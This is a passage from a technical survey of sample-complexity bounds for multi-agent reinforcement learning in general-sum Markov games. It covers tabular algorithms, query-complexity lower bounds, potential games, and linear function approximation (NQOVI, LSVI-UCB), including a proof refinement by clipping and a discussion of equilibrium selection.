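Multi-Nash-VI therefore keeps VI-ULCB's larger bonus, which covers every possible value function. Liu and colleagues note that neither Nash-VI's second bonus nor its use of Bernstein's inequality carries over, which is why the bound has $H^4$ rather than $H^3$. They left open whether the bound's $S^2$ could be reduced to $S$.

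### Exploring first and planning afterwards

Liu and colleagues' other algorithm, Multi-VI-Zero, ignores rewards while it explores. It keeps one table that measures uncertainty,

$$\tilde Q_h=\min\{\hat P_h\tilde V_{h+1}+\beta_t,\,H\},\qquad \tilde V_h(s)=\max_a\tilde Q_h(s,a),$$

and the players take the joint action with the largest entry. The program saves the estimated transition probabilities from the episode with the smallest $\tilde V_1(s_1)$. It then adds estimated rewards and solves the resulting game for an equilibrium.

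Let $\pi$ be any equilibrium of the estimated game. The proof shows that each player's value under $\pi$ in the estimated game is within $\tilde V_1(s_1)$ of both the player's value under $\pi$ and the player's best-response value in the true game. The gap of $\pi$ is therefore at most $2\tilde V_1(s_1)$. The number of episodes is the same as for Multi-Nash-VI.

Multi-VI-Zero needs far fewer equilibrium computations than Multi-Nash-VI. With $H=10$ and $S=100$, Multi-Nash-VI solves 1,000 stage games before every episode, while Multi-VI-Zero solves 1,000 in total, after exploration has ended. The theorem covers every equilibrium of the estimated game, so a designer can wait until exploration ends to choose one, such as the one with the highest total payoff. The same dataset can be used for $N$ different reward functions fixed in advance if the number of episodes is increased by a factor of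 order $\log N$.

In exchange, the algorithm has no regret bound, because the players explore without trying to maximize reward. The number of episodes it needs must also grow with the product of the action counts, since the lower bound for reward-free learning, described in the zero-sum section, already contains $A_1A_2$ for two players.

### A simulator removes the extra factor of S

Better bounds exist for learners with a generative model, the kind of simulator introduced in the zero-sum section. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) derived early bounds for this setting. The newest statement is in the monograph by Chen and colleagues. The learner draws about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples for every combination of state, joint action and step, and solves the estimated game. For $\varepsilon\le\sqrt H$, this takes

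$$\frac{H^4S\prod_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples in total. An episode supplies $H$ samples, so this is as much data as $H^3S\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, less than Multi-Nash-VI's bound by a factor of $HS$. The guarantee is also slightly stronger, since it limits the gap from every starting state.

The second factor of $S$ disappears because the simulator draws independent samples for different steps. If the planner works backwards, the values at step $h+1$ depend only on samples from steps after $h$. They are therefore independent of the samples for step $h$, and an ordinary bound for a fixed function applies. When the players learn from episodes, this independence is lost because the next state drawn at step $h$ is also the state in which they collect data at step $h+1$.

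*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) is one of the two papers to which Chen and colleagues credit the theorem. It studies robust games, in which each player prepares for the worst transition probabilities within a given distance of the simulator's. Its lower bound for these games matches its upper bound in $S$, $H$ and $\varepsilon$, but has the largest $A_i$ where the upper bound has the product of the $A_i$.

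Shi and colleagues also show that a small change in the estimated game can lead to a very different equilibrium outcome. In their example, a fisherman faces law enforcement and loses his licence after 100 punishments. The equilibrium they compute leads to no punishments when one parameter of the game is 0.051, but to the loss of the licence when it is 0.049. A bound on the gap does not determine which of two such outcomes a learner will reach.

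*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) still cites the result of Liu and colleagues for learning from episodes. It writes the bound with $H^5$, apparently because it counts steps rather than episodes.

### What the product means in practice

The table applies Multi-Nash-VI's bound to games with $H=10$, $S=100$, ten actions per player and $\varepsilon=1$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

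| Players | Joint actions per state | Episodes | Time at a million episodes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^2$ | $10^{10}$ | 3 hours |
| 4 | $10^4$ | $10^{12}$ | 12 days |
| 6 | $10^6$ | $10^{14}$ | 3 years |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{18}$ | 32,000 years |

In every row, the bound works out to an average of a million visits per table entry, so it grows only because the number of entries does. The simulator bound is only 1,000 samples per entry, but with six players that is still as much data as $10^{11}$ episodes provide.

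### Finding an equilibrium takes exponentially many queries

We can use a game with one step, one state and two actions per player to test whether the product is avoidable. In each query, the learner picks a joint action and sees every player's exact payoff. Querying all $2^n$ joint actions reveals the whole game, so the question is whether the learner can find an approximate equilibrium with far fewer queries.

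Checking a proposed equilibrium takes far fewer queries than trying every joint action. For each player and each of that player's actions, the learner averages the player's payoff while the others follow their proposed strategies. With 50 players, two actions each, and payoffs between 0 and 1, there are 100 such averages. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 500 queries for each, or 50,000 in total, are enough to estimate them all to within 0.1 with 99% confidence. The game has $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, joint actions.

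Finding the equilibrium is much harder. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) and *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) both trace the series of results that established this. Hart and Mansour proved an exponential lower bound for exact Nash equilibria. Hart and Nisan showed that deterministic algorithms need exponentially many queries to find approximate equilibria. Their bound applies even to approximate correlated equilibria, which randomized algorithms can find with few queries, so it left open whether randomness would also help with Nash.

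Babichenko's *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) extended the exponential bound to randomized algorithms, but for a stricter kind of approximation. In a well-supported $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, every action a player uses must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. An ordinary $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium also lets a player use a very bad action with a small probability. Chen, Cheng and Tang proved a bound of $2^{\Omega(n/\log n)}$ for the ordinary kind. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, raised this to $2^{\Omega(n)}$, meaning at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$ and large $n$. The bound holds for some constant $\varepsilon$, even if a small constant fraction of the players can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Because it is a bound on queries rather than computing time, it needs no unproved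 assumption about computational hardness.

The proof uses the link between equilibria and fixed points, which are points $x$ with $f(x)=x$. An older construction divides an $n$-dimensional cube into $2^n$ smaller cubes and embeds a path among their centres. Away from the path, the function $f$ shifts every point in the same default direction, so evaluating $f$ there doesn't reveal where the path runs. Approximate fixed points exist only near the ends of paths. Rubinstein uses an error-correcting code to place consecutive points of the path far apart, so that $f$ moves every point substantially in many coordinates, except near the ends of paths. It is therefore hard to find even a point that $f$ leaves nearly unchanged in most coordinates, and hard to find strategies that are nearly optimal for most players in the corresponding games.

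### How far the bounds carry over to sampled play

Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, applied Rubinstein's result to Markov games. A one-step game with fixed rewards is a Markov game with $H=S=1$, and each episode answers one query. An algorithm that works for all Markov games must also work for these one-step games, so it needs exponentially many episodes in the worst case.

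The formal statement covers only algorithms that fail with probability at most $2^{-cn}$, but the exponential bound also applies, at a slightly finer accuracy, to algorithms that succeed two times out of three. Checking an output takes few queries, so one could run such an algorithm a number of times proportional to $n$, check each output, and keep one that passes. This would bring the failure probability below $2^{-cn}$ while increasing the number of queries by only a polynomial factor.

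*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that even if every player already knows their own payoffs in full, but not the other players' payoffs, they must exchange exponentially many bits to find an approximate equilibrium. This holds for randomized methods too.

These results rule out any general algorithm whose number of episodes is polynomial in the number of players, but they do not show that the full product $\prod_iA_i$ is necessary. The constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are unspecified, and if $c$ were 0.01, the bound for 100 players would be only two queries. The results also give no specific bound for a game with six players.

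For two players with $N$ actions each, *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* cites a bound by Fearnley and Savani of order $N^2$, the full product of the players' action counts. But the bound applies to deterministic algorithms, so it does not cover a learner that draws its actions from mixed strategies.

For a fixed number of players, the single-agent lower bound from the zero-sum section still applies, so every learner needs at least on the order of $H^3S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. In the six-player example, this is $10^6$ episodes, compared with $10^{14}$ in the theorem for Multi-Nash-VI.

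### Games where the sum is enough

The lower bounds concern the worst case, and some classes of games are easier. In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes policy, a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy changes by exactly as much as that player's value. The two-by-two game from the background section is an example. Its potential is 2 when both players choose the same action, 1 when player 1 plays L and player 2 plays R, and 0 otherwise. If player 1 switches from L to R while player 2 plays R, both player 1's payoff and the potential rise by 1.

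Song and colleagues use this structure in an algorithm called Nash-CA, which reduces the problem to single-agent learning. One player at a time can learn a best response while the others keep their policies fixed, at a cost of about $H^3SA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Each switch that gains a player about $\varepsilon$ raises the potential by the same amount, so there can be at most about $\Phi_{\max}/\varepsilon$ switches, where $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential. When nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$, the policies are an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The total is about

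$$\frac{\Phi_{\max}H^3S\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes, with $\Phi_{\max}\le nH$. If the six-player game in the table were a potential game, this would come to at most $3.6\cdot10^8$ episodes. The price is a worse dependence on accuracy, since halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of episodes by eight instead of four.

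## How does linear function approximation replace the number of states with a feature dimension?

The tabular bounds all grow with the number of states, because the learner can't use experience in one state to learn about another. If the state includes a continuous quantity, such as a position or a price, there are infinitely many states and the bounds give no guarantee. Linear function approximation describes each pair of state and joint action by $d$ numbers, called features, and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The learner then estimates $d$ weights per player and step, however many states the game has.

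### The linear Markov game

A Markov game is linear if there is a known feature map $\phi$, which assigns a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ numbers to each state and joint action, such that at every step $h$

$$r_{i,h}(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_{i,h},\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

The learner does not know the vectors $\theta_{i,h}$ and $\mu_h(s')$. By convention, $\phi(s,a)$ has length at most 1, and $\theta_{i,h}$ and the sum of $\mu_h(s')$ over all next states each have length at most $\sqrt d$. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) gives each player a separate reward vector, as here. Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo omit the player's index from $\theta_{i,h}$, which taken literally would give all players the same reward, but their proof treats the players one at a time and uses separate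 vectors.

If the features are non-negative and add up to 1, each joint action is a mixture of $d$ prototypes, each with its own rewards and its own distribution of next states. With features (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the next state comes from the first prototype's distribution 50% of the time, the second's 30% and the third's 20%.

Under this assumption, the Q-function of every joint policy $\pi$ is linear too. Putting the two formulas into the Bellman equation gives

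$$Q^\pi_{i,h}(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\Big(\theta_{i,h}+\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')\,V^\pi_{i,h+1}(s')\Big)=\phi(s,a)^\top w^\pi_{i,h}.$$

The bracket does not depend on $s$ or $a$, so it is one weight vector for all states and joint actions. This holds whether $\pi$ is an equilibrium, a best response or an arbitrary policy. In the mixture picture, each entry of this vector is the value of one prototype. If the prototypes are worth 4, 6 and 10 to player 1, the joint action above is worth $0.5\cdot4+0.3\cdot6+0.2\cdot10=5.8$. The policies need not be linear, and neither do the state values, because each state value is the payoff of a stage game.

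The assumption is strong but hard to weaken. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, studied the single-agent version, the linear MDP. They show that, under mild conditions, if the Bellman equation maps every linear Q-function to a linear one for every policy, the transition probabilities must be linear in the features. They also show that when rewards and transition probabilities are only within $\zeta$ of a linear model, the bound on their algorithm's regret grows by about $\zeta dH^2$ per episode. With $d=H=10$ and $\zeta=0.01$, that is 10, the largest total reward possible in an episode. Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo prove no corresponding result for games.

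### The single-agent template

Least-Squares Value Iteration with Upper Confidence Bounds (LSVI-UCB), by Jin and colleagues, was the first algorithm for linear MDPs to have polynomial bounds on both running time and the number of episodes without needing a simulator. It fits one linear function to all the targets, whereas a tabular method averages the targets for each table entry separately.

Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step. At step $h$, each past episode $\tau$ supplies the features $\phi_\tau$ of the action taken and a target $y_\tau$, the reward plus the largest current Q-value in the state that followed. Ridge regression then chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

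$$\sum_\tau\big(y_\tau-w^\top\phi_\tau\big)^2+\|w\|^2.$$

The last term keeps the weights small when there are few data. The solution is

$$w=\Lambda^{-1}\sum_\tau\phi_\tau y_\tau,\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_\tau\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top,$$

and the optimistic estimate is

$$Q(s,a)=\min\Big\{w^\top\phi(s,a)+\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\;H\Big\}.$$

Jin and colleagues interpret $1/(\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi)$ as the effective number of observations in the direction $\phi$. The bonus is therefore $\beta$ divided by the square root of a count, as in a table, but the count includes experience with similar actions. Suppose that with three prototypes, the learner has tried the first and the second 15 times each and the third never. Then $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries 16, 16 and 1, and the bonuses are as follows:

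| Features of the action | Effective observations | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 16 | $0.25\beta$ |
| (½, ½, 0) | 32 | $0.18\beta$ |
| (½, 0, ½) | 3.8 | $0.52\beta$ |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | $\beta$ |

The learner has never tried the action in the second row and may never have visited its state, yet this action has the smallest bonus.

With $\beta$ of order $dH$, LSVI-UCB has a regret of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$. The number of states and the number of actions do not appear.

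### NQOVI, step by step

Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo call their algorithm Nash Q-learning with optimistic value iteration (NQOVI). It keeps the regression and the bonus of LSVI-UCB and replaces the maximum with a Nash equilibrium. In episode $k$, it goes through these operations for $h=H,\dots,1$:

1. *Covariance matrix.* It computes $\Lambda_h=I+\sum_{\tau<k}\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top$ from the features of all joint actions that the players took at step $h$ in earlier episodes. One matrix serves all players.

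2. *Stage equilibria.* For the state $s'_\tau$ that followed in episode $\tau$, it finds a Nash equilibrium of the stage game with payoffs $Q_{1,h+1}(s'_\tau,\cdot),\dots,Q_{n,h+1}(s'_\tau,\cdot)$. Player $i$'s payoff in it is $V_{i,h+1}(s'_\tau)$. After the last step, all values are zero.

3. *Regression.* For each player, it computes

$$w_{i,h}=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{\tau<k}\phi_\tau\big(r_{i,h}^\tau+V_{i,h+1}(s'_\tau)\big).$$

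4. *Bonus and clipping.* It sets

$$Q_{i,h}(s,a)=\min\Big\{w_{i,h}^\top\phi(s,a)+\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\;H\Big\}.$$

The players then play the episode. In each state they reach, the algorithm finds an equilibrium of the stage game defined by the current Q-values, draws a joint action from it, and records what happens. If there is only one player, the equilibrium is the action with the highest Q-value, and NQOVI becomes LSVI-UCB.

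The published pseudocode solves the stage game in operation 2 only at the current episode's next state, which the players have not reached yet. The regression in the proof requires an equilibrium at the next state of every earlier episode, as described here, so the algorithm takes a lot of computation.

NQOVI stores the weights, the matrices and the past data, and computes Q-values from the formula as needed instead of filling in a table.

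With $\beta=c\,dH\sqrt\iota$, where $\iota$ is a logarithm, the bonus exceeds $H$ until a direction has about $c^2d^2\iota$ effective observations, which is 2,000 for $d=10$, $\iota=20$ and $c=1$. Until then, the Q-value usually stays at its cap of $H$. In a state where every Q-value is at the cap, each player's payoff in the stage game is $H$ whatever the players do, so any combination of strategies is an equilibrium.

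### What the theorem guarantees

With probability at least $1-(n+2)\delta$, the Nash regret of NQOVI is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d^3H^5K}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The average best-response gap therefore falls to $\varepsilon$ after about $d^3H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With $d=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this is $10^8$ episodes, even if the state space is continuous.

The guarantee bounds the average gap over the policies played. At least one of them must have a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, but NQOVI does not identify which one. Choosing an episode at random gives a policy with an expected gap of at most $\varepsilon$, so its gap is at most $3\varepsilon$ with probability at least 2/3.

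Multi-Nash-VI, the tabular algorithm of Liu and colleagues, can identify such a policy from the difference between its upper and lower estimates. NQOVI computes only the upper estimate. Its regret bound doesn't require a lower one, because the proof limits how far the upper estimate lies above the policy's true value. But this limit depends on the true transition probabilities, so the program cannot compute it.

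A separate test could certify a single policy. If the other players' policies stay fixed, player $i$ faces a linear MDP, still of dimension $d$, whose features are the averages of $\phi$ over the others' actions. LSVI-UCB can then estimate how much player $i$ could gain by deviating, using about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Repeating this for all $n$ players and a few randomly chosen policies would, with high probability, find a policy with a small gap.

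### Where each factor comes from

The proof rests on one formula. For every player and every joint policy $\pi$,

$$w_{i,h}^\top\phi-Q^\pi_{i,h}=P_h\big(V_{i,h+1}-V^\pi_{i,h+1}\big)+\Delta,\qquad|\Delta|\le\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}.$$

In words, the regression reproduces the Bellman equation up to an error no larger than the bonus. The proof applies the formula twice. When $\pi$ combines player $i$'s best response with the others' current policies, the same induction as for Multi-Nash-VI shows that the optimistic value is at least the best-response value. When $\pi$ is the policy the players actually follow, the formula shows that the optimistic value exceeds the true value by at most two bonuses per step. The gap in each episode is therefore at most twice the expected sum of the bonuses over that episode.

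The size of $\beta$ depends on the noise in the regression targets. Each next-state value is a random number between 0 and $H$. If the value function were fixed, noise in $d$ dimensions would require $\beta$ of order $H\sqrt d$. But the value function depends on the data, so the bound has to cover every value function the algorithm might produce, as in VI-ULCB. Jin and colleagues approximate these functions with a finite set, whose size is the covering number. Its logarithm is of order $d^2$, because the functions depend on a $d\times d$ matrix. This raises $\beta$ to about $H\sqrt{d^2}=dH$. NQOVI's proof uses the same count, although in a game the value function also depends on how the stage solver selects equilibria.

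The sum of the bonuses follows from the elliptical potential lemma, which plays the part of the sum $1+1/\sqrt2+1/\sqrt3+\dots$ in the tabular proofs. Each new observation multiplies the determinant of $\Lambda_h$ by $1+\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi$. After $K$ episodes, the determinant is at most $(K+1)^d$, so its logarithm is at most $d\log(K+1)$. This limits how often the players can encounter a large bonus:

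$$\sum_{k=1}^K\phi_k^\top\Lambda_{h,k}^{-1}\phi_k\le2d\log(K+1).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square roots of these terms sum to at most about $\sqrt{dK}$ at each step, ignoring logarithms. Multiplying by $\beta\approx dH$ and by the $H$ steps gives a bound of about $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$.

This calculation uses the joint actions that the players happened to take, while the regret involves expected bonuses. Two kinds of chance separate them: the players' draws from their mixed strategies, and the next states. The resulting differences average out to zero, so over $HK$ steps, they add up to about their maximum size times $\sqrt{HK}$. (Sequences of this kind are called martingale differences.) To measure them, Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo define an auxiliary function that bounds the gap of all players at once:

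$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=P_h\hat V_{h+1}(s,a)+2\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\hat V_h$ is the average of $\hat Q_h$ under the players' policies. Each step can add up to $2\beta$, so the function can reach $2\beta H$, which is of order $dH^2$. The two chance terms therefore contribute $dH^2\sqrt{HK}=\sqrt{d^2H^5K}$.

The proof as a whole yields

$$\sqrt{d^2H^5K}+\sqrt{d^3H^4K}.$$

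The theorem combines the two terms into the simpler but larger $\sqrt{d^3H^5K}$. If $d\ge H$, the second term is larger, and the two-term bound matches that of LSVI-UCB. For example, with $d=100$ and $H=10$, the theorem as stated requires about $10^{11}$ episodes for $\varepsilon=1$, but its proof shows that about $10^{10}$ are enough.

### Clipping removes the extra factor of H

Even when $H$ is larger than $d$, the extra factor arises only because $\hat V$ can be as large as $2\beta H$, although a gap can never exceed $H$. The proof for LSVI-UCB avoids this factor because the corresponding quantity is the difference between two value functions that both lie between 0 and $H$.

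Capping the auxiliary function repairs this:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{P_h\hat V_{h+1}(s,a)+2\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\;H\Big\}.$$

Two steps of the proof need checking. First, $\hat Q_h$ must still bound the difference between the optimistic and the true Q-value for every player. It does, since the optimistic value is at most $H$ and the true one is at least 0. Second, the proof unrolls $\hat V$ along the path of play, using an equation that now becomes an inequality. The inequality points in the right direction, because capping only lowers the left-hand side:

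$$\hat V_h(s_h)\le\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})+2\beta\sqrt{\phi_h^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_h}+\text{(the two chance terms)}.$$

The chance terms are now at most $H$ in size and add up to about $H\sqrt{HK}=\sqrt{H^3K}$, which is always less than the sum of the bonuses. The regret bound becomes $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ for all $d$ and $H$, and the number of episodes becomes $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$. The algorithm does not change, because $\hat Q$ is used only in the proof. Liu and colleagues cap a similar table at $H$ in Multi-VI-Zero, their reward-free algorithm.

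With this, NQOVI matches LSVI-UCB in the number of episodes, provided the covering step is valid for games and the stage solver is exact.

### Back to tables

A tabular game is a linear game with one feature for each combination of state and joint action, so $d=S\prod_iA_i$. The vector $\phi(s,a)$ has a 1 in the position for $(s,a)$ and zeros elsewhere, $\Lambda_h$ is diagonal, and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{t+1}$ after $t$ visits. The table compares the resulting bounds with Multi-Nash-VI's $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ for two players with ten actions each, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$.

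| States | Features | NQOVI, as stated | NQOVI, with clipping | Multi-Nash-VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 (a full table) | $10^{17}$ | $10^{16}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 100 | 10 | $10^8$ | $10^7$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | $10^8$ | $10^7$ | $10^{18}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $10^{14}$ | $10^{13}$ | $10^{18}$ |

In the first row, NQOVI's bound is worse by a factor of a million, even with clipping, because its $\beta$ is larger. The linear proof allows for every $d\times d$ matrix, although the matrix in a table is diagonal, so it needs $\beta\approx dH=10^5$. Multi-Nash-VI's proof allows for every assignment of values to the 100 states, which needs a multiplier of only $H\sqrt S=100$. Its bonuses are therefore 1,000 times smaller, and the number of episodes scales with their square.

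With clipping, features improve the bound only if $d^3$ is less than $S^2\prod_iA_i$. In the game with 100 states, this requires fewer than 100 features.

### How the feature dimension can hide the number of players

The number of players enters NQOVI's bound directly only through a logarithm. However, the features describe joint actions, so $d$ may itself grow with $n$. How fast it grows depends on how the players' actions interact. For six players with ten actions each, a feature map that treats every state separately needs the following number of features per state:

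| Rewards and transition probabilities are sums of terms that depend on | Features per state |
|---|---|
| One player's action each | $6\cdot10=60$ |
| Two players' actions each | $15\cdot100=1{,}500$ |
| All six actions | $10^6$ |

The first kind of game has little strategic content because each player's Q-function is a sum with one term per player, so a player's best action never depends on what the others do. Representing even the two-by-two game from the background section requires features for pairs of actions.

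With features for pairs of players, $d$ grows with the square of the number of players instead of exponentially. However, the bound contains $d^3$, so this slower growth gives an advantage only when there are many players. With 100 states, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the clipped bound for six players is about $3\cdot10^{19}$ episodes, compared with $10^{14}$ for Multi-Nash-VI. The clipped bound is smaller only with 14 or more players.

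None of this contradicts the exponential lower bounds for games with many players, because those bounds concern arbitrary payoffs, and a feature map that can represent every payoff table needs one feature per joint action. For a single one-step game, the players' own payoffs would be enough as $n$ features, but the designer would have to know them already. Giving each player separate features for their own actions also avoids the joint action, but it requires a different kind of algorithm and usually a correlated equilibrium.

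### The distance to the best possible bound

Single-agent lower bounds apply to games, as in the tabular case. For linear MDPs, any algorithm's regret is at least of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ in the worst case. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) credits this bound to Zhou and colleagues, and its algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, matches the bound when $K$ is large. The example again uses $d=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$.

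| Algorithm | Regret | Episodes until the average gap is $\varepsilon$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB (one player) | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ | $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^7$ |
| LSVI-UCB++ (one player) | $d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^7H^8$ | $d^2H^3/\varepsilon^2+d^7H^8/\varepsilon$ | $10^{15}$ |
| NQOVI, as stated | $\sqrt{d^3H^5K}$ | $d^3H^5/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^8$ |
| NQOVI, with clipping | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ | $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^7$ |
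| Rate of the lower bound | $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ | $d^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^5$ |

The second term in the LSVI-UCB++ bound makes the algorithm optimal only when $K$ is very large. In the example, its guarantee is better than LSVI-UCB's only for an accuracy finer than about $10^{-8}$. Comparing only leading terms, NQOVI with clipping needs $dH$ times as many episodes as the lower bound's rate implies.

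LSVI-UCB++ removes the factor $H$ by giving less weight to noisy observations in the regression. To remove the factor $d$, its proof separates the optimal value $V^*$ from a shrinking remainder, as Nash-VI's proof does, so that only the remainder needs a covering argument. The algorithm also keeps the lowest upper estimate so far, so the remainder never grows. Doing this in every episode would make the class of value functions too large, so the algorithm updates the estimates only when the determinant of a covariance matrix has doubled, about $dH\log K$ times. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same rate. Its first version contained an error in how it kept the estimates monotone, which Hu and colleagues fixed by using the rare updates of LSVI-UCB++.

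The improved dependence on $d$ does not carry over to general-sum games, because no single equilibrium value can replace $V^*$. Multi-Nash-VI's bound still has its second factor of $S$ for the same reason. Keeping the lowest Q-values does not help, because a player's value can still rise when the solver switches to another equilibrium.

One-step games avoid the obstacle because they have no next state whose value the learner must estimate. *Incentivize without Bonus* (2025) finds an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum matrix game with linear payoffs from about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which is the optimal rate when one player has only one action. Optimism would give the same rate in a one-step general-sum game with an exact stage solver, because $\beta$ would only need to be of order $\sqrt d$.

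In March 2026, Gonzales and colleagues proved a new regret bound for longer general-sum games. Their algorithm builds on NQOVI but computes a smoothed equilibrium at each stage. For players who are neutral about risk in the environment, the bound's leading term is of order $B\sqrt{d^3H^3K}$, where $B \ge H$ limits the size of the values. This is no smaller than the $\sqrt{d^3H^5K}$ of the original NQOVI theorem, but the new bound also allows for errors in the stage solver.

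Other recent results concern different problems. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) studies learners that imitate experts in discounted linear games. Its bound for an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium grows with $n^4d^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of players. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* covers only zero-sum games. It replaces $d$ with a more general measure of complexity, which reduces to a count of table entries in finite games and to a linear dimension in linear ones. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a lower bound for players who guard against shifts of size $\sigma$ in the transition probabilities. In the worst case, their regret grows in proportion to $\sigma K$, so no amount of play makes the average gap small. This bound does not apply to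 ordinary linear games, for which Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo left lower bounds to future research. None of these later papers proves a lower bound specific to the general-sum case.

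## Does the proof still hold when the equilibrium is recomputed from the data?

NQOVI takes the size of its bonus, $\beta$ of order $dH$, from the single-agent algorithm LSVI-UCB. In a game, this bonus has to cover value functions that depend on which equilibria the stage solver returns. The March 2023 version of the proof does not show that it covers them. The gap matters most for large state spaces, which are the reason for using features, but a small change to the algorithm closes it.

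### Why the bound must hold for many functions at once

The regression at step $h$ treats $V_{h+1}(s'_\tau)$, the estimated value of the next state in episode $\tau$, as a noisy measurement of its expected value. The noise would average out if $V_{h+1}$ were fixed before play, but it may not when the algorithm computes $V_{h+1}$ from the same episodes. For example, suppose the state space is continuous, so that no state occurs twice, and $V_{h+1}$ equals $H$ at every next state in the data and 0 everywhere else. Every measurement is then $H$ although the true expectation is 0, and more episodes do not reduce the error.

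The proof therefore has to cover every value function the algorithm might produce. For a list of $N$ functions, it is enough to allow each a failure probability of $\delta/N$, so that the total is at most $\delta$. This adds only $\log N$ to the squared error. For an infinite class, $N$ is the covering number, here the length of the shortest list that comes within $\eta$ of every function in the class at every state. Up to constants and logarithms, the squared error after $K$ episodes is then at most

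$$H^2(d+\log N)+K^2\eta^2.$$

With $\eta=H/K$, the last term is only $H^2$, so $\beta$ must be of order $H\sqrt{d+\log N}$.

With one player, the value of a state is the largest Q-value there. If two Q-functions differ by at most $\eta$, their maxima do too, so a list that covers the Q-functions also covers the value functions. This is why $\log N$ is only of order $d^2$ for LSVI-UCB. For $d=H=10$, ten million episodes, $\delta=0.01$ and $c=1$, the standard formula allows for about $10^{2{,}000}$ functions, but only the logarithm of this number, about 4,600, enters the bound.

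### A small change in payoffs can move the equilibrium value

Suppose two players get 1 each if both play L, $\alpha$ each if both play R, and nothing otherwise. The stage solver returns the equilibrium with the largest total payoff. As $\alpha$ rises past 1, the chosen policy jumps from L to R, but each player's value, $\max(1,\alpha)$, changes continuously. This jump does not break the covering argument, which needs only the values to be stable. A single agent's best action can also change this abruptly.

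In the two-by-two game from the background section, "both L" has payoffs (2, 1) and "both R" has payoffs (1, 2), so the players' interests conflict. If the second pair becomes $(1,2+\alpha)$ and the selection rule stays the same, the solver returns "both L" for $\alpha$ slightly below 0, which gives player 1 a value of 2. For $\alpha$ slightly above 0, it returns "both R", which gives player 1 a value of 1. Two tables that differ by a millionth can therefore give player 1 values that differ by 1.

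A solver that always prefers "both L" would avoid this jump, but no selection rule avoids all jumps. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, give an example in which there is nothing to select. With payoffs written so that both players maximize, and with labels added, it is:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
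|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | $1+t,\;1+t$ | $t,\;1$ |
| **Player 1 defects** | $1,\;t$ | $0,\;0$ |

Cooperating gives a player $t$ more than defecting, whatever the other player does. If $t$ is positive, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, even when coarse correlated equilibria are included, and both players get slightly more than 1. If $t$ is negative, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, and both get 0.

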